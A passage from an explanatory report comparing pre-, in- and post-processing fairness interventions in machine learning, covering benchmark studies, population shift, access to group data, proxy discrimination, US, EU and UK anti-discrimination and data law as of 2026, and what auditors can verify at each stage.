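In-processing's 20-point advantage is real, but it depends on restricting the model to one question. A model that can use both questions and the group attribute is 85% accurate before any adjustment and 70% accurate after post-processing for equalized odds, the same as in-processing. Whether post-processing can match in-processing in practice therefore depends on how close ordinary models come to the ideal score.

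### Comparing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested this on a large scale after identifying two common problems with earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared fairness methods that used different underlying models, so a method could perform better simply because its model was better. They also tended to set post-processing to equalize error rates exactly, while other methods left some difference between groups.

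Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem with "unprocessing", which reverses post-processing. The researcher takes a model trained for fairness and chooses new group-specific thresholds purely to maximize accuracy. Suppose a fairness-trained model has 80% accuracy and a 5-point gap, and an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a 20-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy to 81%, its underlying score is probably worse than the ordinary model's. Post-processing the ordinary model to a 5-point gap should then leave it with at least 80% accuracy. For the second problem, Cruz and Hardt compared models at the same remaining gap.

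They used four standard learning algorithms, both alone and with five fairness methods. Two of the methods were pre-processing: learned fair representations and a correlation remover, which reduces the relationship between the features and the group attribute. The other three were in-processing: two versions of the reductions approach and a form of gradient-boosted trees with fairness constraints. They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per test. Five of the six datasets came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 million and 2.3 million records, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. The sixth was a medical survey of about 49,000 people. They ran the census tests once with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, which, with the medical test, made 11 tests and 11,000 models.

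In each test, the researchers selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness, and then set its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps. On new data, this model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within the margin of error. The pre-processing methods did poorly on their own. Learned fair representations could make the gap small, but they greatly reduced accuracy.

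Despite this result, fairness methods may still be useful during training. With four racial groups, the most accurate underlying model was an ordinary one on only two of the five census tasks. It used the correlation remover on two others and a version of the reductions approach on the fifth, so the winning procedure combined two stages on those three tasks. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the fairness methods helped by producing more accurate scores. They suggest that this could be because some of these methods use far more computing power, and they cite other research in which fairness constraints made models more robust to mislabeled data. The best of 1,000 models may also be ahead by only a trivial amount, so the choice of method may mean little.

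Some of the tests were also easy. With only two racial groups, even the selected models had error-rate gaps below 10 points on four of the five census tasks before any adjustment, and below 1 point on two of them. Results from the medical survey, which was much smaller, had wide margins of error.

The study covered only tabular data and gaps in error rates. Cruz and Hardt argue that gradient-boosted trees probably produce nearly ideal scores on large tables, which is when the theorem favors post-processing. They leave images and text to future work. A model that classifies photographs could produce scores much further from ideal, and fairness training might then help it learn better features, as in the two-question example.

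### Why benchmarks disagree

Before this study, the usual advice was different. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) tried methods from all three stages on two datasets. Its summary is undated but probably from around 2020, since it describes Fairlearn as having been in active development for about a year. In its *Conclusions*, CDEI describes post-processing as the easiest stage to apply and in-processing as potentially better but sometimes tricky to tune. Pre-processing methods "did not by themselves do enough to mitigate bias".

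However, CDEI's results varied at least as much within stages as between them. Adversarial debiasing was "extremely effective" for demographic parity but disappointing for equalized odds. The reductions approach was very effective for equalized odds but couldn't match adversarial debiasing on demographic parity. CDEI also found some of the implementations in IBM's toolkit "quite poor", so tests that relied on them are weak evidence about the methods and even weaker evidence about the stages.

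Zeng and colleagues found similar variation when they compared their three methods with six existing ones, two from each stage. They trained small neural networks on 50 random splits of each of the census income, COMPAS and law school admissions datasets. Their resampling method gave a better trade-off than the two existing pre-processing methods. One of these, the disparate impact remover, kept accuracy reasonably high but couldn't close the gap completely. The other closed it but lost more accuracy. The three post-processing methods performed about equally well, as expected, since they all estimate the same rule. Adversarial debiasing, CDEI's preferred method for demographic parity, gave worse trade-offs and never got close to parity. Zeng and colleagues were testing their own methods, but the theory explains why their resampling did better than the older pre-processing methods, which don't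 aim for the optimal thresholds.

The amount of data also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues aimed for no gap, the average remaining gap was 0.6 to 1.7 points on the census data, depending on the method, and 3.0 to 3.4 points on COMPAS, which has far fewer records. Switching from the census data to COMPAS changed the gap more than switching between stages did. The equivalence theorem applies to unlimited data, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how their methods behave with small samples.

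In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and one post-processing method, using neural networks on six tabular datasets. They found that pre-processing struggled to achieve very small gaps, however strongly they applied it. Learned fair representations sometimes achieved them, but with a huge loss of performance. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' resampling, none of the four pre-processing methods adjusted its weights to the trained model's gap. The result is therefore good evidence about widely available pre-processing tools, but weak evidence about the limits of pre-processing itself.

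The same benchmark shows that the ranking of methods can depend on the measure used. Defrance and colleagues judged some models by their scores, using the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On a task about public health insurance, an ordinary model achieved 81.2%. Cruz and Hardt's post-processing tool and the reductions approach achieved only about 70%, because both are designed to produce good yes-or-no decisions, not good scores. When they judged the decisions instead, the post-processing tool was among the best, with an accuracy close to the ordinary model's 78.8%. An organization that gives scores to human decision makers could therefore need a different method from one that automates the decision.

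This problem makes some recent evidence against post-processing hard to interpret. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compares its own in-processing penalty with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method on the census income data. The error-rate gaps were almost the same (2.3 points with the penalty and 2.1 with post-processing), but accuracy was 83.3% with the penalty and 80.3% with post-processing. The probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one was also lower with post-processing, at 84% compared with 90%. Changing thresholds doesn't change the order of the underlying scores, so either post-processing started from a worse model or the researchers calculated this probability from the adjusted decisions. If post-processing started from a worse model, the comparison has the flaw that unprocessing was designed to fix. If the researchers used the adjusted decisions, the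 ranking figures are not comparable, though the 3-point difference in accuracy still needs an explanation.

Other recent benchmarks don't compare the stages. For example, Oldfield and colleagues compare models trained on pre-processed data with models trained on the original data. Their software also searches for the decision threshold that best balances accuracy and fairness, so the results partly reflect a choice made after training.

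### Accuracy against biased labels

All of these comparisons measure accuracy as agreement with recorded labels, so a method can score worse for correcting a bias in the records. Suppose that 110 of the 200 people in B with a score of 0.45 would repay, but the lender's records wrongly count 20 of them as defaulters, making the recorded repayment rate 45% instead of 55%. If the lender closes the gap by accepting all 200, its accuracy according to the records falls from 70% to 69%, while its true accuracy rises from 69% to 70%.

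Defrance and colleagues tested for this effect with data on 856 school students. Volunteers had seen some facts about each student and guessed whether the student would succeed. The researchers trained models on these guesses and measured accuracy against both the guesses and the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate against the actual results. The ranking of methods also changed, and those with the best trade-off on the biased guesses did worse on the actual results.

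If this reversal is common, the most accurate model on biased records could be a poor starting point for post-processing. This is less of a problem for Cruz and Hardt's census results because, according to Defrance and colleagues, the labels in those datasets are not biased, though other biases remain. Labels in hiring and policing records may be biased. The evidence for the reversal comes from five random splits of one small dataset. Larger tests would need both the biased judgment and the real outcome for each person, and datasets with both are rare.

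## What access, group data and legal permission each method needs

If interventions at all three stages can lead to nearly the same decisions, the choice between them depends mostly on what each requires. A team may be unable to retrain its model, may not know its applicants' race, or may know it but have no legal right to use it.

### Five meanings of "flexible"

People who call one stage the most flexible usually have one of five properties in mind, and the stages rank differently on each.

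| Property | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with any model | Yes, but the effect varies with the model | Reductions work with most models; adversaries need gradient-based training | Yes, though much better with scores than with bare decisions |
| Needs no retraining | No | No | Yes |
| Can switch fairness criterion | New weights or features, then retraining | New constraint or adversary, then retraining | New thresholds |
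| Handles many groups | More weights, some based on very few people | More constraints and more computing | More thresholds, some based on very few people |
| Adapts to a new population | Correct new data, then retrain | Retrain | Reset the thresholds |

Post-processing does best on three of the table's five rows, but the table leaves out that most versions require data on each new applicant's group. Pre-processing's reputation for flexibility comes almost entirely from the first row.

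Interventions at all three stages work poorly with many groups. A lender that compares two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands has 40 combinations. With 2,000 past applicants, each combination has an average of 50 people, too few to set a reliable threshold. The reweighing formula needs 80 weights and can produce extreme ones for rare combinations. For the reductions approach, going from two groups to 40 raises the upper limit on training rounds by a factor of only about 2.7. But the shortage of data remains, and a lender that wants one classifier instead of a random mixture would have to search over 39 weights at once.

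The methods also differ in engineering effort. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at LinkedIn, rate post-processing as the least work, because engineers can add it to an existing model and run the two versions side by side without knowing how the model works. In-processing takes more effort because each model may need its own loss function and tuning. They rate pre-processing as the most work, because it tends to require detailed knowledge of every model's features and judgments that don't transfer between teams.

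This ranking reverses the usual claim that pre-processing is easy and portable. Part of the disagreement comes from who does the work. At large technology companies, one central team is often responsible for fairness in many models and can't study every feature in each. A data owner with one dataset and many unknown customers can study the features but not the customers' models. The effort also depends on the method, since reweighing uses only the group and the label, while repairing features means working with all of them. Hsu and colleagues didn't measure effort, so their ranking is an informed opinion.

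### When the population changes

A lender that checks its model on last year's applicants will use it on next year's. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) work out which fairness criteria still hold after one common kind of change. Each group's base rate (here, the share who repay) changes, but the mix of features among its repayers and among its defaulters is assumed to stay the same. A fixed rule then keeps the same true and false positive rates in every group, so a rule that met equal opportunity or equalized odds still meets it. Acceptance rates change because they also depend on the base rate.

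Suppose the example lender has reached demographic parity by accepting 60% of each group, and B's base rate then falls from 44% to 34%. B's true positive rate is still 81.8% and its false positive rate is still 42.9%, so its acceptance rate is now

$$0.34\times 81.8\% + 0.66\times 42.9\% = 56.1\%$$

A gap of 3.9 points has opened even though the model hasn't changed. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful threshold rule can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a shift in the groups' base rates only if those rates move in one particular proportion. For this lender, group A's base rate would have to fall by 10.2 points.

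They also show that a lender can reset its thresholds without waiting to see who repays. The simplest form of one technique they use estimates the new base rate from the new acceptance rate. The lender knows the two error rates from old records and now accepts 56.1% of B, so the new base rate must be (56.1 − 42.9) / (81.8 − 42.9), or about 34%. It can then correct B's scores, so that an old score of 0.45 becomes about 0.35, and choose new thresholds. Post-processing is well suited to this repair, but the lender has to know which new applicants belong to B.

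The reassuring result about error rates depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose instead that B's base rate falls because 100 applicants with a score of 0.8 stop applying and 100 with a score of 0.2 take their place, while each score means what it did before. With the lotteries that had given the lender equalized odds, B's true positive rate would drop from 69.2% to 59.1%, while A's would stay at 69.2%. The lender can't tell from the fall in the base rate alone which kind of change has happened. Asiaee and Aryan tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, so their experiments are weak evidence about how often the assumption holds in practice.

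Fair representations face the same problem at the data stage. According to *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), a representation that carries no group information in one population can start to reveal the group when base rates change. The data owner's guarantee of demographic parity for every later model can then fail. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, a representation that hides the group among people with the same label, for each label, keeps that property. The paper adds that deliberately sampling more or fewer people with certain labels also shifts base rates, so a vendor could weaken the demographic parity guarantee just by rebalancing the cleaned data before training.

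If only the groups' shares of applicants change, a fixed rule's rates within each group stay the same. The best rule can still change, because the ideal thresholds depend on those shares. Some methods try to guarantee fairness across a range of shares, but they may produce no model. In the simulations in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), one such method, Shifty, found no acceptable solution in up to five of ten runs at some settings.

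Correcting the training data can help where adjusting outputs can't. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) argues that some apparent conflicts between fairness and accuracy arise because the training population differs from the one the model serves, and that reweighting the data to match removes them. A lender that skipped this step might blame its fairness constraint for errors caused by an outdated sample.

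### Who needs the group attribute, and when

Hsu and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to group data: none; only in validation data, the records set aside for tuning; in training and validation data; and everywhere, including at each decision. The lower levels are easier to obtain. A company might ask a few thousand volunteers for their ethnicity to tune a model, but asking every applicant before deciding is much harder. Many companies also let only a few employees see such data.

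Methods at the same stage can need different levels of access to group data. Reweighing, relabeling, penalties and adversarial training use the protected attribute during development but can produce a model that runs without it. Feature repair is also pre-processing, but it needs each new applicant's group. Group-specific thresholds need the attribute at every decision, while Di Gennaro and colleagues' multiplier network, which also adjusts outputs, doesn't.

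Hsu and colleagues tested close to 400 variations, covering more than 20 methods, two types of model and ten datasets, to find out how much each level of access helps. Their fairness goal, which they call predictive parity, was essentially calibration by group. They measured it by the calibration error of the worst-off group, which is roughly how far that group's scores were from its real outcomes. The table counts the datasets on which the best method at each level beat every method that used less group data.

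| Group data available | Gradient-boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Training and validation | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Everywhere, including at each decision | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Having the attribute at decision time usually helped, and the method that performed best most often gave it to the model as an ordinary feature. Methods that used no group data barely improved on tuning for accuracy, probably because they mostly corrected the largest group's scores. But for tree models, having group labels only in the validation data often helped. One method that used labels this way trained a small second model, which took only the original score as input and focused on the group with the worst errors. Neural networks usually benefited only when group data was available in training.

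Changing the model mattered more than any of this. Averaged over the six census datasets, the least accurate version of the trees was more accurate than the best neural network, and the trees had lower calibration error at each level of group data.

These results don't show which stage is best. The main benchmark compared in-processing and post-processing methods and included no methods like reweighing or feature repair. Predictive parity also conflicts with accuracy less than most fairness criteria do, because better calibration tends to improve both. A lender pursuing demographic parity faces a trade-off with accuracy, and group data could be more or less useful to it than the table suggests.

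### Group treatment through proxies

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that models that use the group attribute only in training to reduce unequal outcomes often still treat people differently by group, despite appearing not to, and do so less accurately. Their criticism covers penalties and constraints, as well as pre-processing that leads to a group-blind model.

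The argument begins with an extreme case. Suppose some calculation $g(x)$ on the other features reveals a person's group exactly. Then for any group-aware rule $f(x,G)$, there is a rule without the attribute that makes identical decisions:

$$\tilde f(x)=f\big(x,\,g(x)\big)$$

A powerful enough training method will find $\tilde f$, because it gives the best accuracy for the required parity. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for $\tilde f$ to be less legally suspect than $f$.

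Usually the features reveal the group only in part. Suppose 80% of the example lender's applicants in A live in the north of a city and 80% of those in B live in the south, regardless of their scores. A group-blind model can then favor B by favoring the south. If it lowers the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 for southerners only, it accepts 64% of A and 56% of B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, and accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. A group-aware lender could have closed the gap completely for the same loss of accuracy.

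Because the rule uses region as a stand-in for group, it also misses some people in B and helps some in A. Of the 200 people in B with a score of 0.45, the 40 who live in the north still get no loan, while 40 people in A with the same score get one because they live in the south. To close the remaining gap, the lender could refuse two thirds of the northerners with a score of 0.55. That would take loans away from about 107 people in A and about 27 in B, the group the intervention was supposed to help.

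Lipton and colleagues produced the same effect in a hiring simulation. Past employers had hired only on work experience. Men had more experience, and women tended to have longer hair. The researchers trained a model with a fairness constraint but no access to sex at decision time, and it nearly equalized men's and women's hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience who would otherwise have been hired.

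They then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, of the 43 test applicants who lost a place because of the fairness constraint, five were women whose other features were more like the men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the constraint favors applicants interested in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those interested in machine learning. This gives women less incentive to enter male-dominated subfields, because those who want to do so are worse off.

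Group-specific thresholds did better than the constrained model in these tests. On the admissions data, the constrained model raised women's acceptance rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Group-specific thresholds raised it to about 100%, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower than the constrained model's. However, the comparison used only one training method, which limits covariance instead of the gap in acceptance rates. On the census income data, that method lowered the ratio from 31% to 29%. The theoretical result that no group-blind rule can beat the best group-specific thresholds at the same acceptance rates is much better evidence for thresholds than the size of the difference in these tests.

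The most important reply is that the better alternative, group-specific thresholds, may be illegal or impossible because the organization isn't allowed to use the group attribute when it decides or doesn't have it. Lipton and colleagues set legal considerations aside when they list the advantages of thresholds. Developers can also avoid the hair-length problem by using only features that are relevant to the decision, but the model then has less information about group membership and can close less of the gap. Lipton and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to do the opposite, since adding a feature that predicts only group membership can make the fairness method perform better.

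A narrower objection is that the argument is about equal acceptance rates and, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't directly apply to equal opportunity. However, the basic equivalence between a group-aware rule and a rule with a perfect proxy holds for any fairness criterion.

### What US law allows

American discrimination law has two main branches. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, whether openly or through a deliberately chosen proxy. Disparate impact covers neutral practices whose unequal outcomes lack a sufficient justification. Disparate impact law gives an organization a reason to reduce gaps in outcomes, but disparate treatment law limits how it may do so.

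In employment, the disparate impact doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. According to FindLaw's summary, Black employees at a power plant challenged a rule that required a high school diploma or a pass in intelligence tests, neither of which was meant to measure ability to do the particular job. Congress later wrote the doctrine into the statute. Section 703(k) of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, requires an employer whose practice causes a disparate impact to show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The employer can also lose by refusing to adopt a suitable alternative practice. A developer who trains many models and finds one with a smaller gap and the same accuracy has, in effect, found a candidate for such an alternative.

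Section 703(l) forbids employers to adjust scores, use "different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added it through section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* to stop "race norming", which converts a candidate's raw test score into a ranking within their own racial group. Group-specific thresholds on a hiring test are almost exactly what the section describes. Feature repair is hardly safer if the feature is a test score, because it also ranks people within their own group and replaces the result. It is less clear whether a score that software calculates from a résumé counts as a "test".

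Section 703(m) is broader. It makes an employment practice unlawful if race or another protected characteristic was "a motivating factor", even alongside other reasons. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), for example, a city threw out firefighters' test results because they showed a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic candidates. Littler (2009), a law firm, explains that the Supreme Court treated this as a race-based decision. It was unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

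Lenders work under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, sex, age and marital status. Outside mortgage lending, its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex unless they are testing their own compliance. A credit card company therefore may not set different thresholds by race, and it usually doesn't know applicants' race. It can guess from names and addresses, but some guesses will be wrong.

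Since 2025 the federal government has been dropping disparate impact liability. According to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an executive order of April 23, 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from guidance, regulation and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 and states that the Act doesn't provide for disparate impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulation has taken this position, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

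Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports the agency's argument that ECOA's text lacks the references to effects that courts have relied on in other laws, and that the old rule rested only on legislative history. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already told Congress in the spring that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

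The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, one of the few ways lenders can openly take group membership into account. These programs let lenders offer credit on special terms to disadvantaged groups, but the rule limits for-profit lenders' use of characteristics such as race and sex to decide who qualifies. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that the CFPB also withdrew its six-year-old guidance on these programs in June. American lenders are now under less federal pressure to close gaps between groups, and the law gives them less permission to do so by openly considering group membership.

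LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and that the rule does not affect state laws. The rule will probably affect credit cards, car finance and personal loans most. Two civil rights and community groups sued over it on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading.

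Employment law has moved less, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself, in section 703(k). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that disparate impact liability in its current form is unconstitutional and proposed a narrower version. Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, welcomes this constitutional analysis but argues that the statute never supported disparate impact claims. The Office's opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind courts, and section 703(k) remains law. An employer that stopped checking its hiring model because of the opinion could still face a private lawsuit.

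### What European and British law allow

In the European Union, a developer first needs legal permission to hold group data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a bank can use sex to correct a model under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to use ethnicity. Guessing ethnicity from names doesn't remove the need for an exception, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic is also protected.

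Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. It let them process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from others, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, extended the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models, but kept the strict necessity test.

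These conditions suit methods that need a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, only during development. A developer can reweight the data or train with a fairness penalty, check the result, and then delete the ethnicity column. Group-specific thresholds need the attribute for every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to delete it once the bias is corrected.

Article 22 of the GDPR also bars fully automated decisions with serious effects unless they meet certain conditions, and bars basing them on special categories of data without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A developer could argue that the AI Act serves a substantial public interest, since its recitals describe bias correction that way. That argument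 is stronger for testing a model than for giving applicants different thresholds.

Legal permission to hold group data doesn't include permission to treat people differently because of their group. EU equality law separates direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact, and it allows some positive action. But in Kalanke (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. A fixed lower threshold for one group would go further than that rule, because it would give an automatic advantage even to people with lower scores.

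The UK's Equality Act 2010 follows a similar pattern. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified unless it is based on age. An employer may favor a candidate from a disadvantaged group only to break a tie between equally qualified people, and not as a general policy, though the Act allows other proportionate measures to overcome a disadvantage. British data protection law distinguishes unusually clearly between using group data in development and using it in decisions. One condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 allows organizations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person.

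### Whether the stage matters in law

The stage of intervention arguably matters legally. The 1991 ban closely describes post-processing, since it refers to scores, cut-offs and results but never mentions training data or loss functions. Timing also mattered in Ricci, because the city acted after candidates had taken the test and some expected promotion. Lipton and colleagues accept that training-time methods fit that ruling well, because these methods resemble designing a fair test in advance. Once trained this way, a model also gives the same answer to two applicants with the same features, whatever their race.

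The opposing view is that only the use of group membership matters. The lender in the earlier examples can accept exactly the same people with weights, costs or thresholds if its model is group-aware, so it would be odd for the law to allow weights and costs but forbid thresholds. The argument extends to a model that has a perfect proxy for the attribute, because removing the attribute changes none of its decisions. Removing the attribute also doesn't hide the purpose, since a penalty on racial gaps is written into the training code, where a plaintiff or regulator looking for direct evidence of intent could find it as easily as a pair of thresholds.

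The second view is closer to how most of these laws work, but "use of group membership" can mean comparing finished models by group, training a model with group data, or applying different rules to people based on their group. Each is harder to defend than the one before, and the stage of an intervention only roughly indicates which of them a developer is doing. Hsu and colleagues describe even collecting and using group data for auditing as legally ambiguous. The law is least certain for a model that is trained with the attribute but makes decisions without it.

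## What an auditor can check at each stage

Limits on how developers may use group membership have little effect unless someone outside the team can find out what they did. Pre-processing has the best reputation for auditability, and Nielsen finds some of its methods easier to inspect than changes to training. The argument is that a developer who changes the data leaves behind both the original and the altered dataset, so an outsider can compare them and measure how far the gap between groups has narrowed before anyone trains a model. By the same argument, changes to training are harder to check because they produce a model with thousands or millions of parameters that nobody can read.

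An auditor may want to know what the developers changed, whether the change affected decisions as intended, and whether the system under audit is the one making decisions about people. Each of these questions needs different evidence.

| Stage | Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Original and altered data, with groups | Which labels, weights or features changed | Whether the deployed model learned from the altered data |
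| In-processing | Training code, settings and logs | Which criterion the training pursued, and how strongly | Whether the logged run produced the deployed model |
| Post-processing | Threshold table, with each person's score, group and decision | The exact rule, and whether each recorded decision follows it | Whether the score is any good |
| Any | Decisions from live use, with groups | The gap in acceptance rates | What caused the gap |
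| Any | The same decisions, with later outcomes | How often accepted people in each group repay | How many refused people would have repaid |

### Readable weights and unreadable representations

Reweighing supports the argument best. An auditor can recalculate the example lender's weights from just four counts, the numbers of repayers and defaulters in each group, and the lender has to explain any weight that differs. Relabeling is nearly as easy to check, because comparing the datasets from before and after shows which 120 labels changed. Finding out why the lender chose those 120 people is harder, because the auditor also needs the ranking model that picked them. Feature repair changes almost every value, but it follows a fixed rule that an auditor can rerun.

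The columns of a learned fair representation no longer stand for income or debt, so comparing them with the original data is close to meaningless. The encoder that produces them is itself a trained model, with its own loss, coefficients and random starting point, so all the argument's objections to in-processing apply to it too. Zemel and colleagues' prototypes are a partial exception, because an auditor can at least read the features of each artificial person. *Pre- and Post- Fairness Processing for Black-Box Classifiers* (2022) describes an encoder that turns each record into a string of bits and makes the result fairer by hiding more bits at the end of the string. An auditor can count the hidden bits, but the count doesn't show what they meant.

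An auditor needs the original data to check even simple weights. The European exception that lets developers use ethnicity to correct bias also requires them to delete it afterwards, so an auditor who arrives a year later may be unable to recompute the weights. Developers can mostly avoid this problem by keeping the four counts, which don't identify anyone in a large dataset. Official guidance on what to keep would help, but it isn't coming soon. Davenport (2025) explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that the working group drafting European standards on data and bias had left this exception out because it is a permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee didn't know how to standardize phrases such as "strictly necessary".

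Developers can measure the effect of changing the data before training, but only on the dataset itself. The example lender's reweighed data were perfectly balanced, yet a group-aware model trained on them reversed the gap in decisions. Zeng and colleagues also warn that disparity can persist after the data have changed. An auditor also can't tell from an altered dataset alone whether anyone used it. A company could hand over a balanced file and deploy a model trained on the original.

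### What training and thresholds leave behind

Changes to training are easier to read than their reputation suggests. A fairness penalty is one line of code and a coefficient, and the costs of 0.4 and 0.6 that let the lender close its gap during training are as easy to read as a pair of weights. But nobody can tell from a penalty, a cost or a weight how it will affect particular applicants, because all three act through training.

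Data-level methods have an advantage here, but it is smaller than the argument implies. A data file stays unchanged after training, and a statistician who has never seen the company's software can examine it. To confirm that a logged training run produced the deployed model, an auditor has to repeat the run with the same data, software and random seed, and may still get a slightly different model. But the auditor has to do the same to confirm that a model was trained on a particular altered dataset.

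Thresholds avoid this problem. The example lender's whole intervention could be the rule "accept scores of at least 0.55 in group A and 0.45 in group B". With a log of scores, groups and decisions, an auditor can recalculate every decision, and a single decision that breaks the rule proves that the system isn't doing what the lender described. An auditor who can submit scores directly doesn't need the log. Testing the midpoint of the range in which a group's threshold could lie halves that range, so seven tests locate the threshold to within 0.01.

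A lottery makes the check less exact. When the lender randomly accepts B's applicants who scored 0.45, each with probability 0.754, no single decision can break the rule. The auditor can only check that the number accepted out of 200 is plausible, here between about 139 and 163. If the lender records its random draws, the auditor can again check each decision.

An auditor can easily find out what a post-processing intervention did by applying the old threshold to the same scores and comparing the two sets of decisions person by person. For interventions before or during training, this comparison needs a second model trained without the intervention, which the developer may never have built or may have thrown away.

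How easily an auditor can read an intervention depends more on the method than on the stage. Four weights or two thresholds are easier to check than any encoder, but not every method that adjusts outputs is that easy to check. Di Gennaro and colleagues' multiplier network is simple for a neural network, but it doesn't fit on one line.

### Certificates for representations

An unreadable representation can still come with a guarantee, and in one respect that makes it easier to audit than readable weights. The proof that a representation independent of the group gives every later model equal acceptance rates has a version for imperfect representations. If $Z$ takes a limited number of values, then for any model $f$ that receives only $Z$,

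$$\big|P(f(Z)=1\mid G=A)-P(f(Z)=1\mid G=B)\big|\;\le\;\frac12\sum_z\big|P(Z=z\mid G=A)-P(Z=z\mid G=B)\big|$$

The right-hand side is the largest gap a hostile vendor could create, by accepting exactly the values that are more common in group A. It depends only on how often each value occurs in each group, so the auditor doesn't have to inspect the encoder.

The example lender's raw score has four values. The groups' shares differ by 20 points at 0.2 and at 0.8 and are equal at the other two, so the bound is half of 40, or 20 points. Whatever a vendor predicts from this score alone, its acceptance rates for the two groups can't differ by more than that. If the lender merged 0.2 and 0.8 into one value, the bound would drop to zero, but no vendor could then predict repayment with more than 52% accuracy. A representation with a perfect certificate can therefore be nearly useless.

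Because the auditor has only a sample, the certificate must include a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 people per group, a standard inequality for sampled proportions gives a margin of about 11 points at 95% confidence, which raises the lender's certificate from 20 points to 31. With 100 people per group, the margin is 36 points. The margin also grows with the number of values the representation can take, and is 19 points for 20 values and 1,000 people per group.

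Most learned representations consist of decimal numbers, with no limit on how many distinct values they can take. *Pre- and Post- Fairness Processing for Black-Box Classifiers* derives the condition under which a guarantee from a finite sample extends to every later user. The $\chi^2$ mutual information between the original features and the representation, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, must be finite for every possible population. A representation with $k$ values always meets this condition, because its $\chi^2$ mutual information can't exceed $k-1$. An encoder that gives every distinct record its own exact decimal number fails. Its later digits could encode a person's group, and no finite sample would reliably expose this. To meet the condition in practice, the encoder has to give different people the same representation or add noise.

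This certificate limits how far acceptance rates can differ between groups. It applies to the population the sample came from and to vendors who add no data of their own. Certifying equalized odds would require separate bounds for repayers and defaulters.

### How many decisions an audit needs

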